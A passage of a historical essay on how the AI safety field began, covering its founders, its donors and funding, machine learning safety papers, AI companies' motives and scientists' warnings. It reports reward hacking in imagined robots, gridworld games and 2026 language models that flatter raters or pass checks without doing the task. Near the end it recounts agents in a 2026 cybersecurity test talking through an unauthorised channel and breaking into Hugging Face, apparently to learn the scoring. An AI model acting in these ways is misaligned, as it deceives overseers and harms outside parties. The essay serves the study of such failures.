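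| | Who is missing | Who else might have raised the alarm | What happens to safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim | Both founders' influence, worried senior scientists and three leading AI companies | Almost nobody until failures become expensive | It starts late and deals first with reliability |
| Manheim's reader | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement | People who already knew the idea of dangerous machines | There is less of it |
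| Brandes | The pioneers of AI safety | Nobody | Hardly anyone thinks it important |

They disagree about where concern comes from. If researchers become worried when they see machines grow more capable, thousands of people were potential substitutes, but most of them were waiting for that progress. If someone has to persuade researchers first, the only substitutes were people able and willing to spend years on an unpopular argument. Another of Manheim's readers pointed out that substitutes are hard to count because almost anyone capable of discovering the risk alone had probably come across Yudkowsky's ideas already. Even Russell, who had raised the question in a textbook in the 1990s, later credited Omohundro and Bostrom with explaining the danger.

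If Yudkowsky had taken an ordinary programming job in 2000, Bostrom, who was already writing about existential risk, could still have opened an institute at Oxford. But there would probably have been no LessWrong, and Tallinn would have needed another introduction to the subject. The field might then have recruited more philosophers and fewer programmers, and published more in journals.

If Bostrom had chosen another branch of philosophy, the Singularity Institute would still have existed, along with the forum and its readers. But the institute would have lacked a colleague with an Oxford post and the book that MIRI found Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman citing in 2015. Professors and company founders might have taken several more years to accept an invitation like the one to Puerto Rico, perhaps until AI systems themselves had made them curious.

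## The donors who paid for the early work

Yudkowsky's institute (MIRI) and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) both depended on outside money, which was scarce for about fifteen years. In 2015 Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* put their yearly budgets at about $1 million each. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI more than £13 million in a single grant. The largest donors may explain why the field grew, but they arrived too late to explain why it began.

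### Small budgets, 2000 to 2014

Brian and Sabine Atkins provided the Singularity Institute's first money in 2000. The institute began accepting donations in April 2001, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The LessWrong post *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax returns, reports that it had about $32,000 left at the end of 2004. Until 2006 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants. According to the returns, no public funds went into these grants, so the money may have come from people close to the institute, such as the Atkinses.

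Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began giving in the winter of 2005–2006, when he matched other people's donations up to $100,000. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. These three gifts made up most of the institute's donations that year. The outsider had expected to find many small donors and was surprised by how much the institute relied on a few large ones.

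Holden Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011 for GiveWell, a charity evaluator he had co-founded. Karnofsky (2011) recorded expenses of about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, less than he could probably have made as a programmer, and Anna Salamon earned $36,000. A few researchers received room, board and $1,500 a month. This pay let people work full time on a problem no university would have hired them to study, but it was too low to attract anyone not already interested.

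The institute had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Without him it would have had $250,000 to $450,000, enough to cover between half and nine-tenths of its spending, so it would probably have shrunk rather than closed. This estimate may understate Thiel's importance, because his support also impressed other people. When Karnofsky complained that few impressive people endorsed the institute's mission, its staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn.

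Tallinn was already a donor by then. He had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone who could refute the institute's arguments, and had found nobody. By his own account, he started with Yudkowsky's writing. This fits the dates better than Fortune (2020), which traces his concern to his early investment in DeepMind, because DeepMind was only a few months old at the time of Karnofsky's interview. By April 2026 he had given MIRI about $1.63 million, almost exactly as much as Thiel's foundation, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*.

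James Martin, a writer on technology, paid for a new school at Oxford to study the major problems of the century, and the school funded FHI. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, writes that Martin's role "cannot be overstated". Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its existence and calls his history partial, but the financial accounts support his claim. From 2005 to 2016, the Martin School supplied 60% of FHI's funding, the reinsurance company Amlin 20%, and private donors the other 20%.

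Neither Martin nor Amlin was paying mainly for AI safety. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers that used the same catastrophe models might fail together. The European Union paid for FHI's first major project, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and was on the ethics of human enhancement. In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes studied less relevant subjects to bring in funding. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, after Bostrom's chapter on AI had started to grow into a book.

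MIRI still had many individual donors after richer ones appeared. In the summer of 2015 it raised $631,957 from 263 donors, its biggest fundraiser until then (Soares 2015). That was about 40% of the $1.58 million in contributions it reported for the year, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The donors gave an average of about $2,400, so not all of their gifts were small, but they were far from billionaires.

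### Academic centres and training

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million in January 2015, most of it meant for technical research (CSER 2015). Musk said he was responding to the researchers who had signed the open letter from Puerto Rico: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Kumar 2015). His gift therefore followed the researchers' concern, though Tallinn had helped pay for the conference that made their concern public.

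FLI set aside $6 million for a first round of grants, but Musk's terms required it to pay out $2 million in each of three years, which made it hard to spend the whole sum if it funded any short projects. Open Philanthropy, which planned to add at least $1 million, helped applicants restructure their budgets and eventually gave $1.186 million. FLI then funded 37 projects. Researchers at FHI received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total, so much of the money went to people already in the field.

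Two years later, Open Philanthropy assessed the grants' effects in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). It thought nine of the projects looked promising and would probably not have happened without the programme. Eight other grants had gone to effective altruists who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway, and at least some of the six policy projects might also have gone ahead. Open Philanthropy thought its own money had made relatively little difference to the programme's wider effects, because FLI would have run the programme without it.

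The average project received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. The programme probably affected which topics academics considered respectable more than how much research they could do. Grantees published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or took part in 87 workshops. Partly because of the open letter, an official at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) contacted Stuart Russell, who argued for similar language in one of the NSF's calls for proposals. Private support may therefore have helped attract public money.

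In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.56 million to open Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell already had about $2.1 million from FLI, the Leverhulme Trust and DARPA, the US military's research agency, but most of it was already committed or soon would be. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding. He had also asked the NSF for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, and Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the answer. Its grant very likely determined when the centre opened. Without it, the centre might still have opened later, depending partly on the NSF's decision.

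The centre made it easier for a doctoral student to study AI safety without leaving computer science. Some later funding supported newcomers more directly. In 2018, the year it received its largest grant, FHI started one programme that employed promising researchers for two years and another that gave scholarships to doctoral students. FHI grew to about 40 staff. MATS and other fellowships later offered similar training on a much larger scale.

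| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | Up to $100,000, matching other gifts |
| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through his Oxford school | FHI | £1.3 million |
| 2007 | Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell | Singularity Institute | $323,000 |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School | FHI | £1.2 million |
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | FLI | $10 million |
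| 2015 | Open Philanthropy | FLI's grants programme | $1.186 million |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5.56 million over five years |
| 2016 and 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FLI | $100,000 each year |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £13.3 million |
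| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $7.7 million over two years |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $11.96 million over five years |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Longview Philanthropy | $17.9 million |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Many organisations | $34.33 million, 86% of it for AI safety |

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, records the two smaller gifts to FLI on pages from 2016 and 2017, both titled *Future of Life Institute — General Support*. It records the Berkeley centre's renewal in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The figure for Longview, which advises wealthy donors on several causes, comes from The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mainly Tallinn's money, comes from the Longterm Wiki,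 a machine-compiled site, and is less certain than the others.

### Whether anyone else would have paid

Karnofsky, who later led the field's largest funder, declined to recommend the Singularity Institute to GiveWell's donors in 2011. He accepted that a badly designed superintelligence could threaten human existence, but he was not convinced that the institute had the right team or approach. He wanted to see patents, commercially useful inventions or publications outside philosophy. The institute said it had no immediate plans for more money, so his refusal probably cost it little.

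By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the cause, as he explains in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay with the same main title as the 2015 survey. His biggest reservation had been whether anyone could do useful work so early. Conversations about open technical problems persuaded him that they could, and he came to think there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. People in the field had spent years trying to persuade him, so Open Philanthropy, which he led, could hardly have created the field.

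The evidence about universities and governments is less direct. Sandberg says academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in one discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. He quotes a LessWrong commenter who complained that a lack of private money forced the institute to chase academic grants and do less important work. After *Superintelligence* appeared, the European Research Council did give FHI €2 million for a project on making decisions when risks are very uncertain.

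Public funders were therefore willing to support some of the same people and work on related questions. The NSF and the US Navy had also paid for Weld and Etzioni's work on harmless software in the 1990s. A researcher who described the problem as software reliability might have won a grant in 2000. A government agency seems much less likely to have paid a salary to Yudkowsky, who had no degree and wanted to build a friendly superintelligence. Records of rejected applications from those years would be better evidence than Sandberg's general description, because they would show whether anyone had applied and been refused.

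In 2016 Karnofsky knew of no private funder of similar size apart from Musk, who had turned his attention to OpenAI. Government funders were interested but seemed to face heavy constraints. Open Philanthropy looks for neglected causes, so it had some reason to see this one as neglected, but it had also worked hard to find out who else was funding the field. Karnofsky's statement is good evidence that no equally large donor was active then, but not that none would have appeared a few years later.

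Between 2015 and October 2018, nine rich donors gave about $583.5 million to non-profits that built AI tools or studied AI's effects on people, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018). One of them, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, gave $125 million to his own AI institute. These donors had enough money to fund many centres like Russell's, if someone could persuade them to care about losing control of machines.

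MIRI's accounts are the best evidence that substitute donors existed. MIRI raised about $61.6 million from 2010 to 2024, and Open Philanthropy gave about a quarter of that. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* places an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave in 2018 and 2021, above Open Philanthropy in its list of donors. The list appears to run from largest to smallest, so this person probably gave more than Open Philanthropy. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, has given $5.4 million, and other anonymous Ethereum investors gave at least $500,000 each in 2017 and 2026.

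None of these people could have replaced Thiel in 2006, because Ethereum did not yet exist and its future investors had not made their fortunes. Before 2010 the Singularity Institute had perhaps three or four large donors, and FHI had one main patron. Someone had to pay before anybody could work on the problem full time, and few people were willing to. Private donors therefore look close to necessary in those years, at least for work that addressed superintelligence openly. It is harder to show that any one donor was necessary. If Martin had spent his money elsewhere, Oxford would probably have had no institute like FHI in 2005, but the Singularity Institute would have carried on.

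### Two losses

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund briefly became one of the field's main donors. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his associates. Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund, wrote that it had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, and the fund's staff resigned. The fund had been running an essay competition with prizes of up to $1.5 million. Beckstead told entrants that it was very unlikely to pay the prizes, and suggested that they submit their work to a competition Open Philanthropy planned for 2023.

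People lost money they had expected from FTX, and some had to cancel plans or look for other work. But the field as a whole kept growing. McAleese's count of people in the field more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, though not all of that was real growth. By spring 2024 Open Philanthropy listed more than 240 grants on AI risk. FLI took in $21.3 million that year and spent $17.4 million, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

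FTX's collapse is a poor test of whether its money made a difference to the field, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month. The attention ChatGPT attracted brought new people, donors and governments to the subject. Without ChatGPT, the loss of FTX's money might have caused years of decline. The field's growth after 2022 therefore shows only that other sources of support were large enough to outweigh that loss.

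FHI's closure in April 2024 shows that money could not keep an institute open when its host did not want it to grow. The faculty had frozen hiring, so much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Sandberg writes that one small grant took 308 emails to reach the institute's account, even after the funder and the university had approved it.

FHI's researchers had other places to work. Its AI governance team, by then its largest, left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Other researchers joined new non-profits. In 2008 they would have had few employers to choose from, and perhaps only the Singularity Institute worked mainly on the same problem.

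MIRI's finances show how much the effect of losing donors depends on when it happens. At the end of 2010 its net assets were about $440,000, enough for roughly eight months at that year's rate of spending. If its large donors had left together, it would have had to dismiss most of its staff within a year. MIRI received an exceptional $25.8 million in 2021, but contributions to it fell to $1.6 million in 2022 and $600,000 in 2024. From 2022 through 2024 it spent $13.4 million more than it took in, and it still had $15.2 million left.

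Other donors also continued to support MIRI. According to the EA Forum, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it nearly $900,000 by June 2022 and almost $3.4 million by April 2026. MIRI survived this drop in funding because earlier donors had given it reserves and a reputation. The Singularity Institute had neither in 2006, so the later survival of MIRI or the field is very weak evidence of whether the institute could have managed without Thiel.

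### Whether donors manufactured the field

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Donald Trump on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The journalist Eva Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks cited the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture. Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She estimated that they had given more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest source. She concluded that the movement was "top down" and had no grassroots.

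Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors paid for a large part of the field. To show that they also created the concern, she would need evidence that the people they funded did not hold it before the money came, or gave it up when the money stopped. But Yudkowsky worked on the problem for years before Thiel gave anything, and staff at Yudkowsky's institute tried to persuade Karnofsky five years before Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority.

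The claim is more plausible for the period after 2015, when academics could win grants by describing their research as AI safety. After the FLI programme, Open Philanthropy became more worried about proposals that were presented as safety research but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. In such cases, donors would have increased the amount of research labelled as AI safety without changing what anyone studied. Comparing applicants' papers before and after they won or lost a grant could show how common this was.

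Most safety papers at leading conferences in 2026 had no visible link to a known safety organisation or funder. Most of their authors do not seem to receive money from these donors, though they may have taken up the subject because donors had made it respectable.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Eva Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics claimed. But the number of separate organisations is weak evidence of independence if many of them rely on the same funder. Adelstein replied more convincingly that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors have had limited success in spreading their own fears, though he was giving his impression and not citing a survey.

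Sacks's claim is about public opinion, so it needs different evidence. He pointed out that 83% of people polled in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries also differ in their economies, their media and how freely people criticise technology, any of which might explain the gap. Sacks would need to show that opinion changed after donors paid for publicity, and changed most among the people who saw it.

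The attack reached the White House in September 2026, when a memo circulated there that called effective altruism alarmist, globalist and sectarian, according to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper that cited Axios. AFP reported that the memo also accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", apparently a reference to its work on animal welfare. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that AI gets the most emphasis in the movement but that global health and development have received much more money for years. The memo's complaints concern the movement's values and politics. Even if they are all fair, they don't show that its donors invented the worry about AI, which Wiener and Good had expressed before most of those donors were born.

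In 2026, the Stanford Review made the more specific accusation that effective altruists had planned a campaign to slow AI down, and had promoted it using that summer's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its best evidence is the timing. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Jacob Coxon 18 minutes before he announced on social media that he was leaving Anthropic, using an account less than a week old. Someone clearly prepared the publicity in advance, but this is common when people resign in protest.

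Much of the Review's other evidence is old jobs, forum accounts, donations, marriages and former relationships. These ties show that many of the people involved belong to one community, which they do little to hide. To show that the alarm was artificial, the Review would need to explain why 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the government to slow down automated AI development. It would also need to show that the break-in itself, which no donor arranged, would not have worried them.

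Donors can also fund a concern that is correct. Medical charities most publicly fund work on the diseases their founders fear, and those diseases are still real. Adelstein argued that the agreement of some wealthy people doesn't count against the risk from AI. It doesn't count in favor of the risk either. Donors can still distort research if they reward only the conclusions they already hold, so readers have good reason to ask whether those donors also support people who disagree with them.

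The FTX Future Fund offered to pay critics who changed its mind about the risk from AI. It estimated that if someone developed human-level AI by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control of the AI. It promised $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved that estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and larger sums for larger changes. The fund planned to judge most entries itself and have independent forecasters check some of them. One reader objected that a person who proved some other cause more important would win nothing. FTX collapsed before the deadline, so nobody learned whether the fund would have paid any critics.

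## Advances in machine learning, AI companies and senior scientists

For the field's first decade, donors could pay people to think about advanced AI, but researchers had hardly any AI worth testing. That began to change in 2012, when faster computers made it practical to train neural networks with many layers, a method called deep learning. Such networks soon played most Atari video games at a human level, as Burden and colleagues recount, and one helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Researchers could now build agents that became very good at whatever their designers rewarded, and see what happened when the designers rewarded the wrong thing.

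### Five problems for machine learning

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues recast the worry about advanced AI as one about accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed machine learning systems. They thought it was unnecessary to invoke superintelligence when discussing such accidents, and that doing so often led to vague speculation. Their main example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

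| Problem | What could go wrong with the robot | Earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean | Little |
| Reward hacking | Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision | Little |
| Scalable oversight | Nobody can check everything it throws away, so it discards someone's phone | Some |
| Safe exploration | It experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | A lot |
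| Distributional shift | It uses habits from the office in a factory, where they are dangerous | A lot |

Side effects show why these problems are hard. A designer could penalise the robot for every difference between the room now and the room at the start, but then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That comparison is also hard to define, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

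Amodei and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Weld and Etzioni on the same problem. They also suggest why so few people had followed it up: serious side effects are much more likely in a complex environment, and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can cheat in a dangerous way. If they are right, experiments on side effects and cheating had to wait for technical progress, but theoretical work did not.

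"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came partly from the community that founded the field. Paul Christiano worked on it with a grant from the Future of Life Institute's programme, which Musk's 2015 gift had made possible, and Karnofsky and Dewey commented on it. But three of its six authors worked at Google, which was not founded out of fear of AI, and they thanked their team for encouraging them to publish. Without the community, machine learning researchers would probably have kept studying safe exploration and distributional shift, which already had a large literature, but they might have taken longer to start on side effects and reward hacking.

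A year later, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind turned several of these problems into simple games on a grid, described in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Fortune (2017) reported that one aim was to find out how to turn off an AI system that became dangerous. In some of the games, the agent sees one score, while a second, hidden score measures what the researchers really want. Standard agents learned to do well on the visible score but failed on the hidden one.

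Language models still fail some of these tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the games to text and tested four models on them. In one game, an agent can take a forbidden shortcut, and a supervisor is only sometimes there to punish it. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28 on the visible score and 13 on the hidden one. In another game, the Chinese model Qwen3 got an excellent hidden score for not resisting interruption, but only because it mistook the square that would shut it down for an object to collect. Training smaller models on the games raised their visible scores but did not improve their hidden ones.

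These were not the best models of 2026. The instructions also left out the purpose of each game, so some failures may have been misunderstandings. In a racing game, one model did much better once Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps, though it still scored less than half as much as a model that had completed laps without being told to.

### From human preferences to products

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, tested a way for people to supervise a system when they cannot check everything it does, or even write down what they want. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. One neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning a reward to everything the agent did. Another network controlled the agent and learned to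 maximise this predicted reward.

Suppose the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂. The model estimates the chance that the person prefers the first clip as e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂). The chance is 50% if the totals are equal and about 73% if R₁ is higher by one. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these estimates fit the choices people made. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would be very hard to specify with a formula.

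Christiano and colleagues connected their work to concerns about misaligned AI, citing Bostrom and Russell. They listed ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, and said their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was making the approach work with deep learning on much harder tasks. Someone else would probably have done this eventually, since both the idea and the neural networks were available.

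Five years later, OpenAI used the method to solve a commercial problem. It had trained its language model GPT-3 to predict text from the internet, not to do what customers asked. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the models' answers, then trained versions of GPT-3 on this feedback. The contractors preferred the answers of a small one of these models to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

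Training the largest version this way took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues, of OpenAI's alignment team, concluded that spending more on alignment was then a cheaper way to help customers than building a larger model. OpenAI used a very similar method for ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

Other researchers were already teaching models to follow instructions because it improved their performance. Google researchers had built FLAN, a collection of language tasks with written instructions, and a separate group had built a similar one called T0. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on both and found that contractors clearly preferred the model trained on human feedback. But the tasks in FLAN and T0 were unlike what OpenAI's customers asked for, and a company with no interest in alignment could have collected more suitable examples. Useful chatbots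 could have been built without safety researchers, though they probably made them arrive sooner.

Following instructions is also only part of safety. The models usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

By 2026, developers routinely trained models on human preferences, and they also trained them on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Some models have learned to exploit this training by flattering the people who rate them or by passing a check without doing the task. Amodei and colleagues illustrated this problem with an imaginary robot, and companies that train language models now face it regularly. By April 2026, there was enough research on it for a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

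### Why companies pay for safety research

A company that sells a language model needs it to follow instructions, so it would fund some AI safety research even if nobody there feared superintelligence. This commercial motive cannot explain all of the funding, because OpenAI was paying for research on human preferences in 2017, three years before it had a language model to sell. The founders' beliefs probably mattered more in those early years.

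DeepMind's founders had mixed aims. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, recalls that the business plan when the company began in 2010 was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else (McDowell, 2026). That plan does not mention safety. But another founder, Shane Legg, had written about the dangers of superintelligence in his doctoral thesis and discussed them openly with LessWrong in 2011, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*.

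When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies signed an agreement that put any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, cites an anonymous source for the agreement and another source who said that all three founders sat on the board. The agreement suggests that the founders cared a great deal about who would control such a system, but it does not show that safety was their main worry, since most founders would like to keep some power over a company they have just sold.

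The evidence on OpenAI is more direct, because a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman made many of the founders' emails public. In May 2015, Altman told Musk he had decided that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement". These messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

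Rivalry was just as important to Musk. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news. He feared DeepMind partly for safety reasons, because he did not want one company to control the most powerful AI, but this fear led him to demand faster progress and higher salaries for staff. The emails are good evidence of what the founders told one another before the company had customers or regulators, but they are only a selection, and OpenAI published some of them to answer Musk's accusations.

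Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Tom Brown, had already helped write one or both of the safety papers of 2016 and 2017. People in the safety community nevertheless disagree about why Anthropic trains such powerful models. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who had helped rebuild LessWrong, summarised the company's plan as doing a lot of capabilities research to earn "a seat at the table". A commenter on the post suggested the simpler motive of building an immensely powerful AI before anyone else did.

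A reputation for responsibility also helps companies hire. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year, although Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers, he told Musk that the team felt great and that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side, but he still wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 or more. Researchers who want to work for a responsible company may accept less money, and a safety team makes a company's claim to be responsible more believable.

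Regulation came too late to explain the first safety teams. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California passed a law that year requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. These laws give a company a reason to keep its safety team even if the company's founders leave or change their minds.

### Endorsement by senior scientists

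Stuart Russell began speaking publicly about losing control of AI in 2013. In April 2014 he published an article on the subject with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, so he was hard to dismiss as an outsider, but some deep learning researchers associated him with an older kind of AI and took little notice. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

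Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had far more influence on these researchers because they had helped invent deep learning. Both played down the danger for years. In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Hinton left Google in May so he could talk freely about the risks. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed this. At the end of May, both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

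Hinton's explanation suggests that scientists endorsed the warnings after AI became more capable. Selman had said much the same about AI researchers around 2014. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same language models and continued to reject the warnings.

It is harder to tell how much these endorsements helped the field grow, because they came only a few months after ChatGPT. The share of safety papers at leading conferences rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, but either Hinton's endorsement or ChatGPT could explain that. Russell's case separates the two effects a little better, since he spoke out when AI could play video games but could not hold a useful conversation. The field grew over the next eight years, but new donors arrived in the same period and may have contributed more. An endorsement without impressive technology was apparently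 not enough to interest most AI researchers.

Governments also acted soon after ChatGPT's release. In April 2023, a month before the extinction statement, Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Much of its original purpose was to build up Britain's own abilities in AI. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently warned about a race to "God-like AI", to lead the taskforce, and it concentrated on safety. It became the AI Safety Institute in November. The government probably wanted to spend money on AI because of the new technology, and the warnings help explain why so much of that money went to safety.

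The United States announced its own institute the same month and later appointed Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety. Without the earlier field, it would have had to look elsewhere for someone who had studied the problem for years. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names, and Britain's became the AI Security Institute.

### Whether the early field caused the progress that made it grow

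In Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that interest in AI safety depended on technical progress: "No progress, no real interest in safety issues." Taken literally, this is false, because the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute both opened when AI was advancing slowly. It is much more plausible as an explanation of why thousands of people became interested later.

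In the same post, Cowen quoted Habryka's view that the alignment, effective altruist and rationalist communities had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If Habryka is right, the early field helped cause the technical progress that later made it grow, so listing the community and technical progress as separate causes would count some of the same influence twice.

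The community played a limited part in founding DeepMind. Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Institute's annual conference because he wanted to meet Peter Thiel, who funded it. He spoke there in August 2010, and Thiel eventually supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million. Jaan Tallinn's fund invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, as he explained in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

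However, Hassabis had wanted to work on AI since the 1990s, and in 1997 he was talking about a program that would beat the best human Go player. He needed an investor more than the idea. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of a book about DeepMind, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few people agreed with him, and declined to invest more in late 2012 because the company had become too expensive and mainstream. If Thiel judged the market correctly, Hassabis could probably have found other backers within a few years.

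Fears about AI played a larger part in the founding of OpenAI. In his first email, Altman began by asking whether anyone could stop AI and ended by proposing to build it. This fits Habryka's complaint that hearing about the danger made people more eager to race. The connection is clearest for Anthropic, whose founders had long been interested in safety. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, also invested.

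Much of the progress these companies relied on came from elsewhere and owed little to people worried about superintelligence. In 2012, Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto built the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. In 2015, Microsoft researchers worked out how to train much deeper networks, and in 2017 a Google team invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

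Investment was also rising before OpenAI existed. According to a chart that Burden and colleagues reproduce, the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled about every two years until 2010, then every 5.7 months until around 2015, and every 9.9 months after that. When OpenAI's founders were discussing their budget in November 2015, Musk thought announcing $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending.

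The community may have had more effect on when people noticed this progress. OpenAI made ChatGPT using a method that safety researchers had developed. Habryka guessed that the method removed an obstacle to selling language models and caused a huge increase in investment, but he was unsure about much of this. He wrote some of it soon after FTX collapsed, while closing an office he had run for people working on existential risk, and he admitted that part of his gloom might come from feeling alienated as the community became more professional. He also thought that openness to strange ideas might lead people both to worry about AI and to build it, in which case the worry would not have caused them to build it.

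Even if the community sped up AI progress a lot, this would have affected when the field emerged much more than whether it did. If the first popular chatbot had appeared in late 2025 instead of late 2022 without the community, Hinton and Bengio might have raised the alarm in 2026, and governments might be opening their first institutes now. The community was necessary for the progress itself only if Google, Microsoft, Facebook and the universities would otherwise have failed for decades to do what OpenAI did, which is very unlikely given their record before 2015.

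### The agent incidents of 2026

In Manheim's story of a world without the founders, engineers start studying safety only when dishonest AI agents cost their companies money. Real agents caused more alarming trouble in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, which resembles the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues had described ten years earlier.

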